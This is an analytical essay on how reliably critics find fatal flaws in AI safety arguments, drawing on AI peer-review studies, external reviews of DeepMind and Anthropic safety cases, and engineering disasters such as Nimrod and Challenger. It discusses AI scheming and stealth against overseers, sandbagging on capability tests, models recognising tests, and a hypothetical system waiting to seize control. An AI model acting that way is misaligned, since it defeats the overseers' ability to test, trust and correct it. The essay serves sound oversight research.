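AI systems now review papers on a large scale, and they can search for flaws far more cheaply than people can. The most detailed measurements so far come from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), which planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers. The errors were mathematical mistakes, inconsistent numbers, misrepresented citations, and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the paper.

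The share of flaws caught ranged from 1% to 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best on machine learning, catching 81% when it had detailed instructions. Skepthical did best on astrophysics, catching 71%. Zubeldia and colleagues built that system, which combines several models with tools for checking mathematics, numbers and citations. Two small models trained specially to review papers caught less than 3% on either subject.

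These rates are well above the 29% in the BMJ experiment, but the errors were different, so this is not a direct comparison of AI with people. Misrepresented citations were also harder to catch than the averages suggest. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 80% of the inconsistent numbers but only 47% of the misrepresented citations, and no other system in the main comparison caught more than 27% of those citations. Skepthical had an advantage here because it always reads the cited paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could have looked up the papers but never did.

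When asked in one sentence for a referee report, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% of the errors in astrophysics and 44% in machine learning. When Zubeldia and colleagues added about a page naming the four types of error, with a short example of each, it caught 53% and 66%. So the model could find many errors that it would not have looked for without the list. The laboratory could give its AI critics a similar list, but it could include only the types of flaw that somebody already knows about.

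Reviewers seem to do worse when the error is in the reasoning. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system caught 27% of the errors, and three others caught between 15% and 21%. These systems used weaker models than the best ones in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, which may explain much of the gap. In some of the failures, the system had noted the error in its log but left it out of the review.

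All these experiments share the weakness that Musa saw in planted software defects. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and Payan (2025) inserted 713 errors that invalidate a paper's main claims, and they describe how hard it was to do so without leaving traces that make an error trivial to find. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives an example in which the planted error contradicts the rest of the paper. The original paper says that a system was trained and tested on separate data. The planted error changes this to the same data, but another section still describes separate data, so a careful reader can find the error by comparing the two passages. Objection 12, however, could be true without contradicting anything in the laboratory's document. Zubeldia and colleagues likewise excluded flaws such as missing controls and inadequate experiments, because there is usually no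 agreed answer to score against.

AI reviewers also raise false alarms. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems reported in unaltered papers were clearly mistaken, but among the stronger systems, 30% of the mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning were false. Judges who have just rejected twenty mistaken objections may be too quick to reject the twenty-first, and wrongful dismissal would then rise along with coverage.

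### Whether AI and human critics find the same things

Adding AI critics helps most if they catch what people miss. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models. About a quarter of the AI criticisms concerned issues that no human reviewer had raised. GPT-5.2 scored higher than each paper's best human reviewer on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported.

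Criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, which limits what a panel of AI critics can add. A single AI reviewer raised issues similar to 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, but Kim and colleagues warn that a panel of several AI reviewers would probably narrow the range of perspectives.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found the same pattern with newer models. On average, all the models flagged about nine of the same paragraphs per paper, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged less than one paragraph that no other model did.

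Differences in method can make AI critics more independent. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test, Skepthical and Claude Code had the same detailed instructions, but one always retrieved cited papers and the other wrote its own programs to check numbers. Whether one caught a numerical or citation error had almost no bearing on whether the other did. If their results were fully independent, the two together would catch about 98% of the numerical errors and 61% of the citation errors. A laboratory would probably gain more from critics that work in different ways than from a fourth or fifth model that reads the document in the same way.

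The figures from Kim and colleagues also show a problem with capture-recapture. For lists of equal length, an overlap of 3% implies several times as many possible criticisms as an overlap of 21%, yet the people and the AI models were reviewing the same papers. Overlap depends on how similar the critics are as well as on how many flaws there are. If the laboratory uses two similar models as its two teams, they will find many of the same flaws, and the estimate of the remaining flaws will be far too low.

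Overlap with human reviewers does not measure an AI reviewer's quality either. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) points out that when an AI reviewer and a person disagree, the AI may have found something the person missed, or either of them may be wrong.

### Flaws that no critic of the time could state

So far we have assumed that critics have some chance of finding every flaw. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists had no chance of finding some of the most important possibilities, because nobody at the time could think of them. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often choose a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the right theory is among those they have considered.

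Stanford's main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. August Weismann had that idea but thought the material was divided as the body grew, so that each type of cell kept only its own share. He did not consider that nearly every cell might keep all of it and use different parts. Both men were excellent biologists, and their evidence fitted the later ideas as well as it fitted their own.

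If Stanford is right, his view undermines the no-alternatives argument for string theory. When scientists can't conceive of the rival theories, they won't find any no matter how many exist, so their failure to find them isn't evidence that there are few.

Sherrilyn Roush replies that present scientists use different methods from past ones, so past failures are a poor guide to how often scientists fail now. Stanford has answered that modern scientists may fail more often, because professional training and competition for grants discourage unusual ideas. Anjan Chakravartty argues that unconceived alternatives do little harm if scientists can identify the parts of a theory that will survive when a better one replaces it. Biologists, for example, still accept that parents pass on something material to their offspring.

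This second reply doesn't help the official much, because a plan with a fatal flaw can't be valuable in the way a partly correct theory can.

*The probabilistic no miracles argument* offers a more useful defense. It treats a long period of stable theories in a field as evidence that there are few good alternatives. The argument has little force in fields where theories keep changing or successful rivals are common. Chemists can cite a long record of stability for the periodic table, but no theory of how superhuman systems will behave has such a record yet.

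It is hard to say how often Stanford's problem affects alignment proposals. A critic can object to a plan without having a complete rival theory, and may suspect that something is wrong with the overseer without being able to explain it. Such general doubts are easier to think of than the theory of heredity that Darwin missed, but they are also easier to dismiss, because the lab can ask for a specific failure and the critic has none to offer.

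Capture-recapture cannot detect flaws that no critic can conceive of. Such flaws appear on neither team's list, so they change none of the three numbers in the formula. Two teams that find 12 and 10 flaws, with 4 in common, will get an estimate of 30 whether the plan has none of these inconceivable flaws or fifty. Planting errors doesn't help either, since nobody can plant a flaw they can't describe.

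## What outside reviewers found in AI safety cases

AI developers have begun to publish safety cases for real systems, and outsiders have reviewed several of them. The reviews show which doubts a developer overlooked in its own argument and how much a reviewer could learn from the published document alone. They can't measure coverage the way the experiments on peer reviewers did, because nobody planted the flaws in these arguments.

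### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. This spared DeepMind the harder task of proving that the model's aims were good, because a model that can't scheme successfully doesn't pose this danger, whatever it wants. The argument makes two claims:

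- A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is the ability to recognize and use facts about itself and its surroundings.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of a top human to sabotage it. To show that the model fell short, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and the model mostly did badly.

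*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six reviewed the safety case. Each member spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, which team member Robin Bloomfield had helped develop. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

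The team first studied the method, then read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Together they worked out what the main claim covered, modeled the system and considered how it could cause harm. They went through the argument step by step looking for defeaters, and judged how strongly the test results supported it. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion.

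The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument and some of its own doubts unusually clearly, but they had to fill in several missing details. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers took it to mean losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the document to release the model or had meant it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which is harsh for a research paper.

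### Which doubts DeepMind had already named

The reviewers' appendix lists 20 defeaters and marks 10 as doubts DeepMind had already identified. Sorting the defeaters by the part of the argument they attack shows which parts DeepMind had not examined.

| Part of DeepMind's argument | Doubts listed | Already named by DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| What the main claim covers | 1 | 0 |
| Severe harm requires both abilities | 5 | 0 |
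| Oversight would work on AI as it does on people | 6 | 5 |
| The stealth tests | 4 | 3 |
| The situational-awareness tests | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | **20** | **10** |

DeepMind was good at finding weaknesses in its tests and its comparison with people, but it named none of the six doubts about the scope of the main claim or about whether severe harm requires both abilities. One of these doubts is that a model with little situational awareness could still do harm if its users supplied the information it lacked. Showing that the model lacks one ability would then not be enough, so the reviewers recommended that DeepMind show it lacks both. If the hypothetical laboratory's own staff wrote the twelve objections, the official should check whether any of them questions the plan's basic assumptions.

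These counts are rough. Two of DeepMind's ten doubts are the same doubt applied to different tests, and one of the reviewers' ten, that a pass mark was arbitrary, repeats something DeepMind seems to have conceded. The reviewers' doubts may also matter much more, or much less, than DeepMind's, as Graydon's criticism of counting implies.

DeepMind also left its own doubts unanswered. It called them important but expected the argument to hold for the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why that risk was acceptable. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, those doubts left the case unfinished even without the reviewers' objections.

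### Does severe harm require exceptional stealth?

The comparison with people depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting it. They looked for counterexamples and found two accidents.

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. It cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, the people who made the changes had access to an important system and the usual checks failed, so no stealth was needed.

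CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half of the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers themselves had set for severe harm. Neither accident involved anyone who meant to do damage, so DeepMind could reply that it was only discussing deliberate sabotage. The two examples would then no longer count against the premise, but DeepMind would still need evidence that ordinary oversight stops deliberate sabotage. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader made huge unauthorized bets. This example is closer to DeepMind's concern because the trader knowingly broke the rules, but he also hid what he was doing.

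Five of DeepMind's own doubts are about whether AI is harder to oversee than people, for example because it acts faster or because companies may watch it less closely. None of the five is about whether oversight of people works well enough in the first place. Outsiders who knew the history of other industries were able to raise that question.

### What the failed tests show

The reviewers judged the test results by their likelihood ratios. They thought numbers would be too subjective, so they rated the support in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

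The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness. A model that lacked the ability would fail the tests, but so might a model that had the ability but used tools badly, or one that would do better with a memory and more information about its surroundings. DeepMind had mostly tested the bare model, which is one of eleven components the reviewers identified in the system people would use.

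The number of tests also made the evidence look stronger than it was. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose a model without the ability is twice as likely to fail each test as a model with it. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks the ability by 2,048, while three would multiply them by 8. Someone who began with even odds would be more than 99.9% sure that the model lacked the ability after eleven failures, and 89% sure after three.

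The model might also have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind had named this possibility but had not ruled it out. The possibility is an undercutting defeater, like objection 7, that the laboratory's system behaves well only when it detects a test.

Even a perfect argument that a model is too weak to do harm would soon stop applying. DeepMind applied its case only to immediate successors of the tested models, within four months. The reviewers point out that developers are working hard to give models better planning and situational awareness, because customers want them. The laboratory could not use such an argument at all, since a system that does research better than any human can hardly be that weak.

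### Plain reading and structured review

The six reviewers wrote down their doubts after one reading, before the structured analysis began. Their combined lists already included many of the problems they later developed in detail. All of them saw that the case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety engineering found more problems at this stage.

At the end of the project, the team went back to the early lists and found a few significant points that six weeks of structured review had not developed:

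- The case deals with whether the model can scheme and ignores whether it is inclined to.
- It treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, although a model could have the ability in part.
- A model would not need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind presents an argument about inability, but its reliance on human oversight makes it partly an argument about control.

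Structured review made the doubts more precise and tied each one to a particular claim. It also led the team to check DeepMind's sources, and they found that a paper cited to show that situational awareness is necessary also describes failures that don't require it. But it did not replace the first reading, and the laboratory would benefit from keeping the lists from both.

The comparison isn't a fair test of either method. The same people did both, and they had learned Assurance 2.0 the week before their first reading, so that reading was already partly structured. A better experiment would give the same safety case to two separate teams and let only one use Assurance 2.0.

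### What the review could not show

The reviewers say their counter-cases argue only that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion, not that severe harm will occur. The conclusion may still be true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody knows which of the 20 doubts, if any, would be fatal. Capture-recapture would not work for estimating how many doubts both sides missed, because the reviewers had read DeepMind's list before they made their own.

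The reviewers' approach makes their verdict harder to interpret. They set out to prove that the system was not safe to use, which is a good way to counter a developer's bias toward its own argument. They also say that the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field. If a team like this would reject every current AI safety case, then a rejection is about equally likely whether the system is safe or dangerous, and it should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger. It is still a reason for the official not to rely on the argument.

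DeepMind has not had a second round to answer the 20 doubts. A better definition or an unpublished document might resolve some of them, and others might have no answer. The reviewers say that if they had worked closely with DeepMind, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information. The official can do this with the laboratory, and the replies would show which objections are hard to answer.

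### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviewers with more access can check whether a developer's claims are true as well as whether its argument is valid. METR, a research nonprofit, has reviewed several reports by Anthropic on the risks from its models.

METR's October 2025 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, along with other materials, and agreed with the assessment.

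METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, one dated February 11, 2026, and another it received on March 3, so it had some of the back-and-forth that the DeepMind reviewers lacked. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved some parts.

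METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR had doubts about the survey evidence and thought the report had neglected the ways AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

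Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. It divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims. The seventh, "Threat modeling is sufficient", means that Anthropic claims its list of dangers is complete enough. The laboratory's table does not include this claim.

The third claim is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Each of these four grounds alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and they could fail together. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If they do, the alignment tests would be less reliable, and the experience with earlier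 models might be too, since Anthropic presumably learned about those models partly through tests.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report, with very different levels of access for each. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because they saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

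To review the automated research section of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR had about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

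The difference between the public and private reports helps to explain the disagreement. In the public version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was literally consistent with that figure, but it would have given most readers the wrong impression, and nobody could have discovered this from the public report.

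The public still can't check METR's reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could state its overall conclusions about risk freely, but an official who reads them has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

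Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that trust in METR's reviews is misplaced. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies, though it does accept free use of their models. It also published unwelcome conclusions in May and November, which a reviewer under the companies' influence would have been less likely to do. Friendly reviewers could still accept weak replies without noticing, and would then wrongly dismiss objections more often, even if they found every flaw.

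### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI adopted safety cases in the autumn of 2026. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It expects them to be less rigorous than those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity appears at each level of AI capability. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented safety cases as part of the company's process, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

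As of early December, no outsider seems to have published a review of an OpenAI safety case. The closest thing is a pilot program, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work on site to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The program has rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors could test the facts behind a safety case, as METR did at Anthropic, but someone would still have to check whether the conclusion follows from those facts.

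### Whether decision makers understand what they approve

A good review is of little use if the decision-maker doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a safety case used to be good evidence that its writers understood their system. They think it is becoming weaker evidence, because developers are in a hurry and AI can now write documents that seem coherent without anybody understanding them.

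One proposal is for decision makers to write a short safety case whose main claim is that they understand enough to make the decision. To support it, they have to show that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise four things: the system in its setting, the argument that it is safe, the decision, and how they have framed it. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

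The safety argument itself must be coherent and supported by evidence, and any conflict with outside knowledge must be explained. Its simplifications must also be accurate enough for the decision. For example, the laboratory assumes that its overseer would catch the same share of real errors as it does of planted ones. The official would have to ask whether that assumption is close enough to the truth.

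One test could be to ask the official to predict what the first six months would look like if objection 12 were correct and the system was waiting until it could seize control. An official who understands the objection would expect nothing unusual, and so would be less impressed by six good months. Expecting small warning signs would show that the official had missed the point. Such tests could make officials less likely to dismiss objections wrongly, but they would not reveal an objection that nobody had raised.

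Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. In one, a fictional robotics company had to decide whether to let an AI agent write the code for robots that work alongside people. Team members played the roles involved and used DeepMind's safety case as a starting point. Trying to justify their understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the argument for its safety.

The other was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The team chose it because the uncertainty and the stakes are far higher than in the robot case. They found that the method still worked, but with a different kind of evidence. A robotics company can measure its own system, while an argument about superhuman AI has to rest largely on theory, so the decision maker must ask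 what connects the theory to known facts. The same demand applies to the laboratory's plan and to the pessimists' case against it, so an official who rejected the plan because of this book would also have to show that they understood the book's argument.

Neither trial measured whether real decision makers understand the arguments they approve. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so they don't know whether the tests are practical or whether people who pass would make better decisions. They also suggest that if people cannot understand highly advanced AI, that may itself be worth knowing. An official who could not explain why the reply to objection 12 should be true would have learned something about the plan, even if no critic could prove the reply false.

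## The engineering record of safety arguments made before operation

Engineers approved machines based on written arguments long before anyone wrote a safety case for an AI model, and we now know the outcome for many of those machines. For each one, it helps to ask what people argued beforehand, what happened, and who had seen any fatal flaw. Perhaps nobody had raised it, or someone had raised it and been wrongly dismissed, or the people in charge had known about it and accepted the risk.

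Famous cases are a poor sample of safety arguments, because these arguments tend to become famous after fatal accidents. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) retells a wartime story about a biased sample. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armor to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armoring the places without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. A list of engineering disasters has the opposite gap. It leaves out the arguments that held up, so it can show how a bad argument gets approved but not how often that happens.

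### The Nimrod: a hazard on the list

On September 2, 2006, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started when fuel touched a very hot pipe in a compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The danger came from three design changes, made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

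The Nimrod had a recent safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared most of it, a Ministry of Defence project team finished it in 2005, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined how all three had missed the danger. Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

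The fire hazard from the pipe was listed as H73, but BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At the handover in 2004, the company gave the misleading impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. According to Army Technology, the team's leader later told the inquest that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". He also said the team had rated an explosion "improbable" when the rating should have been higher.

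This was a wrongful dismissal, but the safety case had also missed part of the flaw. H73 concerned the pipe that ignited the fuel. The fuel most likely came from an overflow during mid-air refueling, and the inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have identified that risk too. A hot pipe looks more tolerable to someone who hasn't thought of a way for much fuel to reach it. Judges can therefore dismiss a fatal flaw because critics have identified only part of it.

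Many of those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but much of it predated the refueling equipment and the air force's heavier use of the aging aircraft, which began in the late 1990s. The record also contained warnings, since Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s and a hot-air pipe had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004.

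Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft did not help write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The official could ask whether the staff who work with the laboratory's overseer every day had read the twelve replies.

### Challenger: who has to prove what

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The rockets' joints had rubber seals that stiffened in the cold. On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, hot gas had leaked badly past the seals, and forecasters now expected a night below freezing. NASA managers replied that the data were inconclusive, because gas had also leaked on a much warmer flight. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved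 the launch. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven crew members.

The engineers had warned about the flawed joint the night before Challenger's launch, and NASA had known for years that its failure could destroy a shuttle. Managers had accepted that risk flight after flight, and each safe return made it seem smaller. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, told the presidential commission that NASA had in effect reversed the usual burden of proof by asking them to prove that the launch was unsafe.

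If the official makes the same demand for proof, they will dismiss objection 12 whether or not it is true, because nobody can prove today that the laboratory's system is waiting until it can seize control.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers would have been more likely to take the warning about the seals seriously if they had started with the engineers' estimate.

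### Castle Bravo: nothing to dismiss

Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test, nobody pointed out that its designers had wrongly neglected lithium-7. Fallout from the unexpectedly large explosion reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Ord and colleagues stress that this happened in a hard science, to people who knew the stakes were high. Reviewing the objections and replies more carefully would not have helped, because no one had raised an objection about lithium-7. Someone would have had to check the assumptions that seemed too obvious to defend. The laboratory's table also omits such assumptions.

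### The Reactor Safety Study: a good list and a doubtful number

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team used fault trees and similar diagrams to trace how a reactor could fail, and estimated that its core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978, reviewers appointed by the commission concluded that the method was sound but the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low.

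In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The study had warned that small leaks and human error were a greater danger than the huge pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on. In 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant, and operators had made a similar mistake without serious harm. This general type of accident was therefore known, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

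Later accidents allow a rough check of the study's predicted rate. By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At that rate, about 0.7 core melts should have occurred. Five cores had melted in three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident per 4,800 reactor-years or one melted core per 2,900, so the observed rate was four to seven times the predicted one.

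People disagree about whether this comparison is fair. The study examined two American reactors, not Soviet ones like Chernobyl's. American reactors had only one of the three accidents, in fewer than 4,000 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one accident in that time was almost one in five. Engineers also improved many plants after each accident, so the older record may overstate today's risk. But some critics also count partial meltdowns in early reactors, which raises the observed rate. An estimate for one type of plant could be right even if it doesn't match the worldwide record, but so few accidents can't confirm a rate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, even after thousands of reactor-years of operation.

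### Why disasters do not reveal the rate of wrongful dismissal

Investigators found earlier warnings behind the Nimrod, Challenger and Three Mile Island accidents. It is tempting to conclude that people usually dismiss fatal objections, but disasters can't show this. Among unsound plans that pass an examination, the share with a flaw that critics had raised is

cr / (1 − c + cr)

where c is coverage and r is the rate of wrongful dismissal. For the weaker examination described earlier, with c = 0.7 and r = 0.3, the share is 41%. For the better one, with c = 0.95 and r = 0.05, it is 49%. The weaker examination lets through about five times as many unsound plans, yet inquiries into the resulting disasters would find earlier warnings slightly *less* often.

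We can calculate r from disasters if we know the coverage c, which is the share of fatal flaws that critics raise. For example, if half of all disasters followed a dismissed warning, then r = (1 − c)/c. In that case, r is 43% if critics raise 70% of fatal flaws and 5% if they raise 95%.

Measuring r directly would require collecting objections that proved correct and counting how many engineers had accepted in time. When engineers fix a flaw before anyone gets hurt, there is no inquiry, and no industry seems to keep a full record of such cases. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were, because investigators know which memo to look for among hundreds about dangers that never materialized. The Nimrod and Challenger cases show that people can dismiss a fatal objection even when lives obviously depend on the answer, but not how often this happens.

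### Studies that count the successes too

Groundwater models predict, for example, how pollution will spread underground. In 2005, the hydrogeologist John Bredehoeft concluded from limited evidence that surprises occur in 20–30% of model analyses. He defined a surprise as new data that overturn a model's basic picture of what is underground.

There was too little evidence for a precise rate, and some of those models may still have been good enough for their purpose. The figure also counts only surprises that somebody later discovered. Even so, it gives some idea of how cautious the official should be. Around a quarter of the hydrogeologists' models started from the wrong picture, even though hydrogeologists can drill a well to check their ideas. The laboratory has no such check, because its theory is about the aims of a system that does not exist yet.

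Smaller errors are also common. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, largely because of rounding and copying mistakes. They also cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use. Hospitals get the dose wrong for about 1–2% of the drugs they give, even though they have strong reason to be careful. Most of these mistakes do little harm, but a long safety argument has many steps where a mistake could matter.

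In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for errors of reasoning in safety cases. They found eight that were publicly available and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two were preliminary arguments about European air traffic, one for flying aircraft closer together vertically and one for managing the whole airspace as a single system. The third was for storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation. Two reviewers read the waste argument and the main diagrams of the other two, then agreed on which passages were fallacious.

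| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flying closer together | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first total of 29 is inflated because it counts the same bad inference 15 times. Counting that inference once leaves 15 separate fallacies, only one of which both reviewers found. A third reviewer would probably have found more.

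Some of the fallacies were serious gaps. The whole-airspace case contained an argument that each region would be safe but left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. The laboratory could make the same mistake if it showed that its overseer and monitor each work but did not examine how they work together.

The waste case is the closest of the three to an untestable alignment proposal, because its claim covers ten million years. Both reviewers found it the most convincing. One of its arguments was that nobody had identified an issue that could compromise safety, but it also included independent evidence, such as comparisons with natural radioactivity. The case assumed that future people would dig with technology similar to today's. Greenwell and colleagues could not see how to avoid that assumption, but they noted that unforeseen inventions could make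 the analysis irrelevant.

These counts don't show how many of the three systems were unsafe, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Greenwell and colleagues left deliberate deception off their final list of 33 fallacies because they assumed safety arguments would not contain it, but the Nimrod inquiry found that BAE Systems had deliberately kept the number of unresolved hazards from its customer. The list also omits errors made in refuting objections, because refutations seldom appear in safety cases. The laboratory's table consists almost entirely of refutations, so this evidence does not cover its most important weakness.

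### Why airliner software has worked

Commercial aircraft are the best evidence that people can make sound arguments about failures too rare to test for. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that no aircraft of a given type should ever have one. A successful type may make 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so its critical systems must fail no more than about once in a billion hours.

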